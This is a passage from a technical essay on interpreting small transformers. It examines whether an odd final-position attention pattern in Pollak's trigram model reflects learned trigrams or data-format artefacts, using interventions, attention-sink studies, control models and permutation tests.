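The exact match between attention and correct predictions is also evidence about the data. Suppose there really are 277 distinct trigrams, and the generator plants them in filler that it doesn't check for accidental pairs. The 48 positions that Pollak compared in each sequence would then contain about two accidental prefix pairs on average. Since Z rarely follows an accidental pair, the match would usually fail within a single sequence.

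The probabilities also conflict with this picture. If the Zs of 277 equally common trigrams make up 5% of the tokens, planted pairs of X and Y are about as common as accidental ones. The ideal probability of Z after X and Y is then about 0.51, but Pollak's models averaged 0.71 and 0.80. An overconfident model could exceed the ideal, but an average of 0.80 would imply a loss of at least about 4.18, which is higher than the full model's reported 4.157.

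If the 277 trigrams are distinct, the generator probably didn't leave accidental pairs as they were. It may have removed them from the filler, or completed them by writing Z whenever X and Y came up at random. Completing them would make about 4.9% of the tokens predictable without planting any trigrams separately, which is very close to the stated 5%. It would also explain the exact match, because every prefix pair except one at the very end would be followed by its Z. If the 277 are repeated occurrences of a shorter list, the agreement with 5% is a coincidence and the exact match could come from a small batch.

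A generator that completes prefix pairs would still leave one at the end of about 5% of sequences, where there is no room for the Z. These accidental pairs could explain some of what Pollak saw. A generator that filters out prefix pairs might remove these final ones, depending on whether it checks for pairs or complete triples. If it removes every accidental pair, they could not explain any of what Pollak saw.

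### Heads fitted to blocks of six

Format can also shape the attention patterns a model uses to make predictions. In one informal experiment, small attention-only transformers learned 24-letter sequences, each made by repeating a six-letter block, such as ABCDEF, four times. The experimenter compared a two-layer model with a one-layer model that used smeared keys, which mix each position's key with the previous position's key so that a single layer can act as an induction head.

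In the one-layer model, two of the four heads attended to the last few letters and lowered their probability. The format makes this useful. After the first block, the next letter is always the one six places before it. The five letters in between are the rest of the block, so none of them can come next unless the block contains repeats. A head that suppresses recent letters therefore removes most of the wrong candidates. The experimenter thought this elimination appeared because the model had four heads for only six possible letters, a ratio far from that of a general language model.

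The experimenter analysed the weights and predicted that the models would fail on one kind of block. Sequences such as AABBCC are legal but rare, and they require the model to repeat a letter it has just seen. Both models had much higher loss than average on these sequences. The models differed when the first 12 letters consisted of two different blocks, XYZRST and then ABCDEF, which could be followed by a repeat of either block.

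| Sequences | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Doubled letters, such as AABBCC | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Two blocks, then the first block again | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Two blocks, then the second block again | 0.73 | 6.42 |

For the last two rows, the experimenter measured the loss only on the final 12 letters, so these figures are not directly comparable with the test-set figures, which presumably include the unpredictable first block. The models still differ strikingly in the last row, where the two-layer model tended to return to the first block it had seen, while the one-layer model leaned towards the most recent one. In training, all the blocks in a sequence are identical, so both rules give the same answer and the ordinary test set would not have distinguished them.

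The suppressing heads in this experiment arose as an artefact of the data format, but they function as part of the task circuit. They lower the loss by using the structure of the data, which includes a block length that the experimenter could have chosen differently. A model trained on blocks of three would need the letters that these heads suppress. A head in Pollak's model might similarly use a regularity in where the generator puts trigrams, and its attention would then affect the model's predictions.

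### An unintended term in the labels

An accidental feature of the training set-up misled researchers studying a different kind of toy model, which has an MLP and no attention. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute 100 functions. Each function was a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network can compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the rest, for an average loss of 0.0833. The trained network did better when few inputs were active at once, which suggested that it was performing computation in superposition, using its neurons to compute more than 50 functions.

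Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the fixed random embedding at the start of the network. This embedding, $W$, spreads 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions. The network has a direct connection from the embedding to the output, which reads the inputs back as $W^\top W x$. Random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so each input comes back with a little of the others mixed in. The target was $\text{ReLU}(x) + x$, which left the neurons to produce

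$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W^\top W.$$

The experimenters intended the neurons to learn only the ReLU functions, but the second term, $Mx$, let the neurons lower the loss without computing extra ReLUs.

Bhagat and colleagues first reproduced the result in a simpler network with $M$ written explicitly into the labels. When they set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. Using a random matrix instead of the original restored the advantage, and a larger matrix increased it up to a point. To test whether the mixing term only helped training find a good solution, they took a network trained with it and continued training on clean labels. The network immediately returned to the naive loss.

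The original design choice partly hid the problem. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports choosing 1,000 dimensions because the trained network then beat the naive baseline. Choosing a format because it gives the expected result makes it more likely that the format produced that result. The paper also acknowledges that compressed computation and computation in superposition might differ.

Although the original experiment had not shown that 50 neurons could together compute 100 functions, a later one supports that wider hypothesis. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing term and replaced the squared error with its fourth-power equivalent, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. With squared error, their network still learned half the functions and ignored the others. With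 the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was about 28 times higher than the network's.

The method used in this case, removing one feature of the set-up and measuring what changes, is also useful for a trigram model. The comparison ends there, because a script that drops the last output does not add a false target as the mixing term did. But an unusual end token, a fixed trigram location or a flaw in the filler could reward a model for something other than recognising trigrams.

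### Positional shortcuts

When the correct answer tends to appear in a predictable place, a model can learn the place and ignore the content. Such a model can make the same predictions on the training data as one that uses the content, but very different predictions on other data.

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, studied this choice in a single attention layer. They trained it on a target that mixed two attention patterns, one determined by token content and the other by fixed positions. The training loss had one minimum where the layer attended by position and another where it attended by content. The positional minimum had the lower loss when there was little data relative to the size of the embeddings, and the content minimum had the lower loss once that ratio passed a threshold.

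In an example with two-token sequences, the attention layer's positional solution performed worse than a plain linear layer that could only use position. The attention layer beat that baseline only once it had learned to use content and had enough data. Comparing an attention layer with a purely positional baseline can therefore show whether the attention layer's extra flexibility improves performance.

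Cui and colleagues analysed the minima of the loss, not the path training takes to reach them. They usually had to start training close to a minimum to reach it. From random starting weights, training could reach either minimum or get stuck elsewhere. Their model also had simplified query, key and value matrices. The result shows that more data can change which solution is best, but not which solution a particular trigram model will learn.

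Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, followed training more directly, in a task where a trigger token appears twice and the model must copy the token that followed it the first time. Each training sequence has $\ell$ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and the same number between the token to be copied and the second trigger. The second trigger is therefore at position $2\ell + 3$, and the answer is always at position $\ell + 2$.

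With $\ell = 3$, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5. The model can search for the earlier trigger and copy the next token, as an induction head does, or it can learn a shortcut and always copy the token at position 5 when it reaches position 9. Both methods work perfectly on the training data. If a test sequence has one irrelevant token at the start and five in the middle, the second trigger is still at position 9 but the answer moves to position 3. The induction head still copies the answer, while the shortcut copies the irrelevant token now at position 5.

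Kawata and colleagues found that variety in the distances weakens the shortcut. Each value of $\ell$ teaches a different pair of positions, so the positional signal splits between them. The rule for matching triggers is the same for every distance, and its signal adds up. They measured the balance with a max-sum ratio. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of distance $\ell$, this ratio is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

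A fixed distance gives $R = 1$, while distances spread evenly from 3 to 8 give $R$ of about 0.27. A low enough $R$ leads to an induction head, and a high enough $R$ leads to a shortcut that fails on some shifted sequences. The threshold falls roughly in proportion to the number of trigger tokens, because more triggers split the content signal.

The proof covers a simplified one-layer model whose inputs already include the previous token, trained with one large gradient step for each of two weight matrices. In a standard three-layer transformer trained with AdamW, more varied distances also improved accuracy on shifted sequences, although the transition was less sharp. When a model failed, Kawata and colleagues could check whether it had copied the token at the predicted wrong position, which would be stronger evidence of a shortcut than low accuracy alone.

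Pollak's model doesn't need to find an earlier trigger, but if his generator put Ys in only a few slots, the head could learn to attend to the previous token in those slots whatever the tokens were. His single plotted example, at position 18, wouldn't reveal this. The exact match across a batch makes such a rule unlikely at ordinary positions, and rules out a head that always attends to the previous token. The last slot has the same place and role in every 50-token sequence, so varying the content can't remove a positional preference there unless the loss includes that slot.

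### Changing the format

Some format tests need no retraining. In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) kept the words of each sentence the same but moved all their position numbers later by the same amount. Most of the language models they tested became worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical, though RoBERTa was affected less. GPT-2 gave over 70% of sentences their highest probability when they started at the usual first position. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) found that GPT-2's most likely next token stayed the same under moderate shifts, so a shift can change the probabilities without changing the top prediction.

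The same test on Pollak's model could use 30-token sequences, placed once in slots 1 to 30 and once in slots 21 to 50. If the last token attends to its neighbour only in the second placement, slot 50 or slot 49 is responsible. If it does so in both placements, but only after a prefix pair, the token pair is responsible. The later placement leaves slots 1 to 20 empty, which never happened in training, so the experimenter should also test other placements that stop before slot 50. Sinha and colleagues had a similar problem with special tokens at the start of sentences and got better results when they left one in its usual place.

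Cutting a sequence short can't test whether being last matters in itself, because the causal mask makes the attention at slot 40 identical whether ten tokens follow it or none. Testing the effect of varied length would require training a model with, say, 60 positional embeddings on sequences of 40 to 60 tokens. Slot 50 would then be last in some sequences and have a scored target in longer ones. If dropping the last output caused the original pattern, the pattern should disappear from slot 50 and might reappear at slot 60, which would still never receive a gradient.

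Starting each training sequence at a random slot from 1 to 11 would have a similar effect while keeping every sequence 50 tokens long, because slot 50 would usually fall before the end of the sequence. *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) lists this among several methods for training later positions better, along with random padding at the front and drawing position numbers from a range longer than the sequence. Training the slots more evenly might also change how the head learns adjacency at other slots, so the comparison should include the whole attention pattern and not just the end.

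The most direct test is to give slot 50 a target by drawing 51 tokens, feeding in 50 and scoring all 50 outputs. In one version, the generator treats the fifty-first token like any other, so it can be the Z of a trigram. In another, that token is always random. If the pattern at slot 50 disappears in both versions, the missing target is the likely cause. If it disappears only when the fifty-first token can complete a trigram, the lack of trigrams to complete at that slot is a better explanation. If it remains in both, including in sequences without a prefix pair, neither the missing target nor the lack of trigrams is needed to produce it.

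An experimenter can test the effect of accidental pairs in a trained model by replacing only the token in slot 49, so that the last two tokens form a listed pair in half the sequences and an unlisted pair in the other half. Each Y should appear equally often in both halves, and no X should occur earlier in the sequence. If attention to slot 49 rises only for listed pairs, the trigram circuit is active at the end of the sequence. If attention is high in both halves, the pairs don't explain it. Retraining the model on filler without accidental prefix pairs would show whether those pairs shaped the head during training.

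## Does the pattern change the model's predictions?

Changing the data format can show where an attention pattern comes from. To test whether the pattern affects the model's predictions, an experimenter can alter the head's attention, without retraining the model, and compare the predictions before and after. The attention weights alone are not enough, because a head may attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it.

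### Weight and contribution

A head's output at position $t$ is a sum with one term for each token it reads:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, f(x_s),$$

where $f(x_s)$ is the input at position $s$ after the value and output matrices have transformed it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each whole term instead of the weight $A_{t,s}$.

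Suppose a position gives token A an attention weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. If A's transformed vector is (0.1, 0) and B's is (0, 6), A contributes (0.09, 0) and B contributes (0, 0.6). B's contribution is almost seven times as large as A's, even though A looks nine times as important as B in the attention plot.

Similarly, BERT's separator tokens receive large attention weights but contribute little, because their short transformed vectors largely offset those weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight on separators and the length of their transformed vectors, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

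A vector's length can also mislead, because a long vector that adds 5 to every logit has no effect on the probabilities. In a one-layer model without an MLP, an analyst can avoid this problem by using the OV table, which gives the effect on each logit separately.

### Removing the head and averaging its pattern

The simplest intervention removes the head's output at Y, leaving only the direct path from the current token to the prediction. If the head carries information from X, the probability of Z should fall sharply. If the probability doesn't fall, the head may do nothing, or it may be a cancelling head, which suppresses Z after a wrong predecessor. In the earlier example of a cancelling head, the direct path adds 8 to the logit of Z after every Y. Without the head, Z gets a probability of 0.98 whatever came before Y. The model then does slightly better on planted trigrams, but its loss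 after Ys with the wrong predecessor rises from about 4.3 to 8.0. The test therefore has to include those Ys.

Setting a head's output to zero can also introduce effects that have nothing to do with the head's role. Suppose a head always writes either +4 or −4 in some coordinate. Zero is the average of the two, but the MLP never received it in training and may respond unpredictably. A safer replacement is the head's output on another randomly chosen sequence, which is at least a value the head normally produces.

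A second intervention keeps the head but gives it the same attention pattern for every sequence, usually the average over the dataset. If the head implements a trigram, this should make the model's predictions worse. Suppose 5% of positions hold a planted Y, and the head gives the previous token a weight of 0.92 there and 0.07 elsewhere. The average weight is 0.11. If a weight of 1 on X would add 8 to the logit of Z, the average pattern cuts the increase from 7.4 to 0.9, and the probability of Z falls from 0.96 to 0.03. If the predictions stay about the same, they don't depend on the head's attention varying between sequences, and a fixed mixture of tokens is enough.

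A public interpretability challenge supplied a model of this second kind. The one-layer transformer has eight attention heads and an MLP. It reads two integers from 0 to 112, followed by a token that is always the same, and answers 0 or 1. It is right on 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Two researchers fixed every head's attention at its average, and the model was still right on 92.7% of pairs. They concluded that the variation in attention was mostly noise, which the model had learned to work around. The fixed mixture of the two integers' embeddings already separated most of the pairs with answer 0 from those with answer 1, so the MLP only had to check, roughly, whether two conditions on the integers were both true.

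Fixing the attention pattern raised the error rate from 1.4% to 7.3%, so the variation mattered to the trained model. The new errors were concentrated near the thresholds of the two conditions, as the researchers had predicted. They suspected that a model trained with fixed attention would do almost as well as the original, but they didn't train one. The model still needs attention, because the last token is always the same and the final position can get information about the two integers only through the heads. Without the heads' output, the model would give the same answer for every pair.

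### Moving attention and swapping tokens

An experimenter can also change the attention at a single position. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a convenient method, which adds $\ln \eta$ to one token's score before the softmax. This multiplies the token's weight by $\eta$ and then rescales all the weights to sum to one, keeping the others in proportion. With $\eta = 0.01$, a weight of 0.92 on X falls to about 0.10. If the model has a trigram circuit, Z should become much less likely. If Z stays equally likely, the model wasn't using its attention to X.

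The experimenter can also test the other direction by placing X ten positions before Y, where the head normally ignores it, and raising its attention weight to 0.92. If X's value vector carries the information, the model should predict Z even though X is in the wrong place. For comparison, the experimenter can force the same attention onto an unrelated token. Z should then stay unlikely if the head reads X, but become likely again if the head is a cancelling head, because a cancelling head stops suppressing Z whenever its attention leaves Y.

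Replacing X with another token while keeping Y is less artificial, since the model could have seen the new sequence in training. If the model uses a trigram circuit, the attention to the previous token and the probability of Z should both fall. If only the attention falls, the model probably predicts Z from Y alone. If only the probability falls, the head attends to the previous token whatever it is, and the change in prediction comes from the head's value vectors, which differ between tokens.

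Swapping the previous token changes both its key, which attracts attention, and its value, which the head copies. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can run the model on a sequence with the wrong predecessor and patch in only the key, or only the value, from the sequence with X. The table shows the effects predicted from the hand-built attention scores for the cancelling head and for a head that adds 8 to the logit of Z when it reads X in full.

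| Patched in from the sequence with X | Probability of Z if the head reads X | Probability of Z if the head cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Key only | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Value only | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Key and value | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The two heads have the same attention pattern and almost the same predictions on normal sequences, but the key patch has different effects on them. In a one-layer, one-head model, the previous token can affect the prediction at Y only through the key and the value, so if patching both failed to restore Z, the experiment would contain a mistake.

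To test the query, the experimenter has to take one from a sequence with another token in Y's place, because in a one-layer model Y's query is the same whether or not X comes before it. If the head is part of a trigram circuit, attention to X should then fall, because the new query no longer matches X's key. If attention stays high, the head's attention is not specific to the pair.

### Causal scrubbing

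Each of these tests checks one part of an explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, combines them into a general procedure. The researcher first states a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter and what information each carries. The procedure then replaces every activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

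For a trigram head, the hypothesis might be that the prediction at Y depends only on X, Y and their positions. The experimenter could then take Y's query from one sequence, X's key from a second and X's value from a third, as long as the relevant token is in the same position each time. The keys and values of the other tokens can come from unrelated sequences. The experimenter should measure the loss separately at Ys, because random filler dominates the overall average.

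Redwood Research tested a standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. In this account, the key carries information about the previous token, while the query and value carry information only about the current one. The researchers scored each explanation on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. The standard account scored 35%. Letting the head compare three consecutive tokens and receive information through more routes raised the score to 86%. The standard account described a real mechanism but left out much of what the model used.

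A high score doesn't prove an explanation correct either, because causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that omits a suppressing component if the test uses only inputs where suppression does harm. Testing a cancelling head only on planted trigrams would have this problem. Redwood Research also noted that the procedure can use only inputs from the dataset, although this matters less for a trigram model because the experimenter can generate any sequence. One author later wrote of being unsure what the percentages mean. That author would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but found it unclear how useful the lower-scoring explanations were.

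### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that a head attends to when no other token provides useful information. Sinks are a difficult case for these tests because the attention pattern doesn't reflect the content of the sequence, but the head may still depend on it. The hand-built trigram head uses its own token as a sink.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, produced sinks in a model almost as small as Pollak's. In their Bigram-Backcopy task, each sequence begins with a start marker and continues with characters drawn from a fixed table of which character tends to follow which. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is instead a copy of the one before the trigger.

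The model had one layer, with one attention head and an MLP. The head attended to the previous character after a trigger and to the start marker elsewhere. The start marker's value vector was unusually short. When Guo and colleagues removed the attention output, predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing, but predictions after other characters didn't change.

Attention to the start marker can still make a difference. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a single head to write nothing for some tokens and cancel the rest, with an extra token at the start as a possible sink. The head gave the sink 99.3% of its attention when it had to write nothing and 1.2% otherwise. The sink's transformed vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one.

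| Intervention | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Move the attention to the other tokens | 0.144 |

Setting the sink's value to zero has little effect on the error, but moving attention away from the sink makes the error more than seven times as large. This is because the head copies nothing useful from the sink, but attending to it keeps the head from copying something harmful. The largest error in the table comes from giving the sink a value it never has in normal use. That result shows that the head would copy whatever the sink contained, but it doesn't measure the sink's normal effect.

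Other sinks do carry information. Fesser and colleagues trained a second model to find one token in a sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every position. Its heads also concentrated on a single token, but setting that token's value to zero in either layer raised the error from 0.05 to more than 3. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in large vision models, but replacing an informative-looking sink's value with one from another image usually had little effect, so the sink may add much the same vector to every image. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that sinks in language models often act similarly, as a nearly constant bias.

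### Whether a model needs its sink

Guo and colleagues also followed their sink through training. The model had almost solved both parts of the task within 1,000 steps, but attention to the start marker kept growing and its value vector kept shrinking long afterwards. The two changes reinforce each other, because attending to the marker affects the output less when its value vector is short, and more attention there increases the training pressure to shorten the vector. In a simplified version of the model, with the value held small and constant, the marker's score grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\text{training time})$, so training for 100 times as long adds about 2.3 to the score.

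The simplified model also has perfect solutions without a strong sink, although training usually produced a strong sink. By contrast, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is unavoidable on a related task, which is to output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. As the error of a one-layer softmax attention model approaches zero, its attention to the start marker must approach 1 at almost every position without a trigger. A version that replaces the softmax with ReLU solves the task with no attention to the marker. Guo and colleagues likewise found that ReLU attention removed the sink from their model, which still learned its task.

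The two theoretical results can be reconciled because they make different assumptions about the input. Guo and colleagues assume fixed token counts, so the start marker's value can cancel the other tokens' contribution. In Ran-Milo's task the token contents are random, so no fixed value can cancel them and the head has to avoid attending to those tokens.

Work on larger models suggests that an attention sink can be useful, or even necessary, in one architecture and dispensable in another. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help language models avoid mixing too much information between tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sinks appear only after effective training on enough data, and that their position depends on the loss function and the data. It also found no sinks in models of up to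 a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report that they could suppress sinks without making language models worse.

Gating, which lets a head scale down its own output, is one way to make a sink unnecessary. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that, as language models trained, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers of the standard model but stayed much lower with gating. In the vision models of Fesser and colleagues, gating removed the sinks that wrote nothing, but the number of sinks that added a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A retrained model may thus develop a new pattern in place of the old one, so it is a poor guide to what the old pattern did in the original model.

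The trigram task is less strict than Ran-Milo's. When a head attends only to the current token, its output depends only on that token and its position, and the direct path can learn to compensate for it. Pollak's model therefore doesn't need a separate sink, which fits his expectation that idle positions would attend to themselves.

Slot 49 would make a poor attention sink for the last position. Ignoring layer normalisation, the value at slot 49 is the sum of a token part and a positional part. The positional part is the same in every sequence, so it can't cancel the contributions of 75 different tokens. Unless all the tokens have similar values, a last position that attends to slot 49 will copy something that changes from one sequence to the next.

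### Predictions and training loss

The attention at Pollak's last position therefore probably changes the predictions there, and moving it elsewhere would probably change them too. Neither effect would show that the model learned the pattern because it helped with the task. If the training loss never included the last output, a random positional vector could direct attention to slot 49, and the head would still copy whatever was there.

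Suppose this adds 3 to the logit of one token. Its probability rises from 0.013 to 0.21, which would look like a real prediction in the output. If the last position had a random target, the average loss there would rise by 0.19, and the loss averaged over 50 positions would rise by about 0.004. If the position had no target, the training loss would not change. An experimenter should therefore report the effects on the logits and the loss separately, and calculate the loss over the same positions used in training.

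The loss doesn't fully explain why a pattern exists either. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, most of the sink's later growth happened when the loss had almost stopped falling. Slightly weakening attention to the start marker at the end of training might barely raise the loss, even though that attention built up through many small updates that each lowered the loss a little. A small effect on the final loss is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is accidental.

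Recent studies of how sinks form have the same limit. In *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), changing the internal states of language models just before a sink appeared altered the sinks in later layers. This is evidence about what produces sinks within a single run of the model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified several components that create GPT-2's sink and showed that disabling some of them greatly weakened it. The paper claims to explain only how the sink works, not when training favours a sink.

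## Would the pattern appear in a model with no trigrams to learn?

Interventions can show what a trained model does with its attention. To find out whether the trigrams caused an attention pattern, an experimenter has to train control models with the same architecture on data without those trigrams. If a control develops the same pattern, the trigrams were not necessary for it.

### Four control models

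| Control | Architecture and initialisation | Format and optimiser | Frequent prefix pairs | Predictable Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Same | None | None | None |
| Trained on filler alone | Same | Same | None | None |
| Z redrawn after each prefix pair | Same | Same | Same | None |
| Original task, new seed | Same, with new random values | Same | Same | Same |

An untrained model shows what the architecture and starting weights produce by themselves. In a model like Pollak's, they would produce very little, because attention starts out nearly uniform. Almost any training that enlarges the query and key matrices could make attention less uniform, so a difference from the untrained model is weak evidence of learned trigrams. A stricter control shuffles the entries within each trained matrix, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement.

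Training on filler alone adds the format and the optimiser. If the last position still attends to its neighbour, the pattern doesn't need trigrams. If it doesn't, the format may still cause the pattern in a model trained on trigrams. The best prediction for random filler is the same uniform distribution at every position, which a model can learn without attention, so the query and key matrices may hardly develop. Any format effect that depends on a trained head would then be missing. For example, the conjecture that training makes slot 49 attract attention assumes a head that has learned to attend to its own token, and training on filler doesn't reward that.

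In the third control, the generator plants X and Y side by side as often as before but draws a new random token for Z each time. The model can still learn from the current token alone that Y tends to follow X. Looking back from Y to X barely improves its predictions, because every possible next token has a probability of about 1/75 whether or not X came before. In the original task, Z has a probability of 0.80 after X and Y at the illustrative rate used earlier. The two training sets differ only in whether the pair predicts the next token. The first control compares a trained model with an untrained one, which also differ in everything else training changes, so the third control isolates the trigram much better.

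The generator has to redraw Z every time, because picking new Zs once and keeping them would only produce another list of trigrams. A small dataset that the model sees repeatedly causes a similar problem, because the model can memorise the random Zs. Attending to the previous token can also still lower the loss if the same token can be the Y of one pair and the X of another, since the previous token then helps to show which role it has. Drawing first and second tokens from separate sets, in both tasks, removes most of this benefit.

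Even a clear difference from the third control wouldn't prove that the pattern helps with the task. If slot 50 never had a target, learning the trigrams could still produce the pattern by amplifying a chance match between the slot's random vector and the neighbouring key, even though the pattern would do nothing for the task.

The fourth control repeats the original task with new seeds. It shows whether the pattern was an accident of one run, but it can't separate the effect of the trigrams from that of the format, because every run has both.

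### A permutation test with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter trains one model on the original task and 19 controls on the version with redrawn Zs, each model with its own seed. Each model's score is its attention weight from the last position to the token before it, averaged over the same 1,000 test sequences. In this invented example, the original model scores 0.46, one control scores 0.52, and the other 18 controls score between 0.02 and 0.31.

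If $b$ of the $m$ controls score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + m}.$$

Here $b = 1$ and $m = 19$, so $p = 2/20 = 0.10$. If that control had also scored below 0.46, the p-value would have been 1/20, or 0.05.

If predictable Zs made no difference to the score, the original model would be one more draw from the same distribution as the controls, and each of the 20 models would be equally likely to rank first. The formula adds the 1s to count the original among the 20. Since $b$ cannot be less than zero, 19 controls cannot give a value below 0.05, even if the original scores 0.99. With 20 controls the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 99 it is 0.01.

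Training several models on each task is more efficient, needing eight models instead of 20. With four on each task, the eight scores can be divided between the tasks in 70 ways, so if the original-task models have the four highest scores, the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This design tests whether trigrams tend to raise the score, rather than whether one particular model stands out. The experimenter can also train the models in pairs, one on each task, starting from identical weights, including the same random vector for slot 50. If the original-task model scores higher in all of five pairs, the p-value is $1/2^5$, or 0.031.

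These values hold for a score chosen in advance. If the experimenter tests all 50 positions separately at a threshold of 0.05, about

$$50 \times 0.05 = 2.5$$

of them will pass on average even if no effect is real. (The first position has no predecessor, so the exact figure is 2.45.) If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. They aren't independent, because all the positions share the head's matrices, but the average of 2.5 doesn't depend on that.

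The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. That gives 0.001 here, which no position can reach with fewer than 999 controls. A single test on each model's most extreme position needs fewer controls. The experimenter rescales the score at every position by its mean and spread over all 20 models, takes the largest value for each model, and compares the 20 maxima.

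Pollak noticed the last position because it looked odd in his plots. Choosing a position that way is also a kind of multiple testing, even if nobody calculates 50 p-values. Testing the last position in newly trained models would avoid the problem.

### Why more sequences don't help

A million sequences run through one trained model all use the same vector for slot 50, so the number of independent observations supporting a claim about what training produces is the number of training runs.

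Let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ be the standard deviation of the score between models and $\sigma_{\text{seq}}$ its standard deviation between sequences within one model. With $S$ models and $N$ sequences for each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seq}}^2}{S N}}.$$

With invented standard deviations of 0.15 between models and 0.30 between sequences within a model, one model with 10,000 sequences gives a standard error of 0.150. Ten models with 100 sequences each give 0.048 from a tenth as many sequences. Treating the 10,000 sequences from one model as independent replicates would give 0.003, which is 50 times too small.

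The right unit depends on the claim. The figure of 0.003 is correct for a claim about the one model. For a claim about trigram models in general, the list of trigrams should also change between runs, because a single list may contain unusual overlaps.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for how many it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, argues that interpretability has a similar problem and proposes the permutation test above as a remedy, with randomised networks as controls.

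The researchers tried the test on probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. In the first experiment, a probe had to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activity of BERT. It did much better than random guessing at every layer. But when the researchers trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the random ones, although the later layers showed an upward trend. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

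In the third experiment, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the final layers. Training therefore added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

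Much of the information about parts of speech is already in BERT's token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that the other layers lack it. Guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network computes. For Pollak's last position, the equivalent of guessing is uniform attention, and a weight above 0.02 would be equally weak evidence of learned trigrams.

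Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a related problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often score these features automatically, using a language model that reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of it. The language model then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are ones where the feature is active.

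Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. They compared the trained models with several random versions. One had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained embeddings. Another control used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

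In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. This is probably because a random transformer still gives a word the same starting vector each time it appears. One feature from an untrained model, for example, was active on the word "trainers". Such a feature is easy to describe and requires no learned computation. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. This spread increased with depth in the trained model but stayed low in the random ones, a difference that did not appear in the usual score.

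They say that autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones. The problem also seems smaller in small models. Their random versions scored relatively poorly at 70 million parameters, and they cite earlier work in which automated scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers. The overlap in the 6.9-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about how well such scores would work on a model like Pollak's. A random control is still worth running, because nobody can know in advance which measures will fail.

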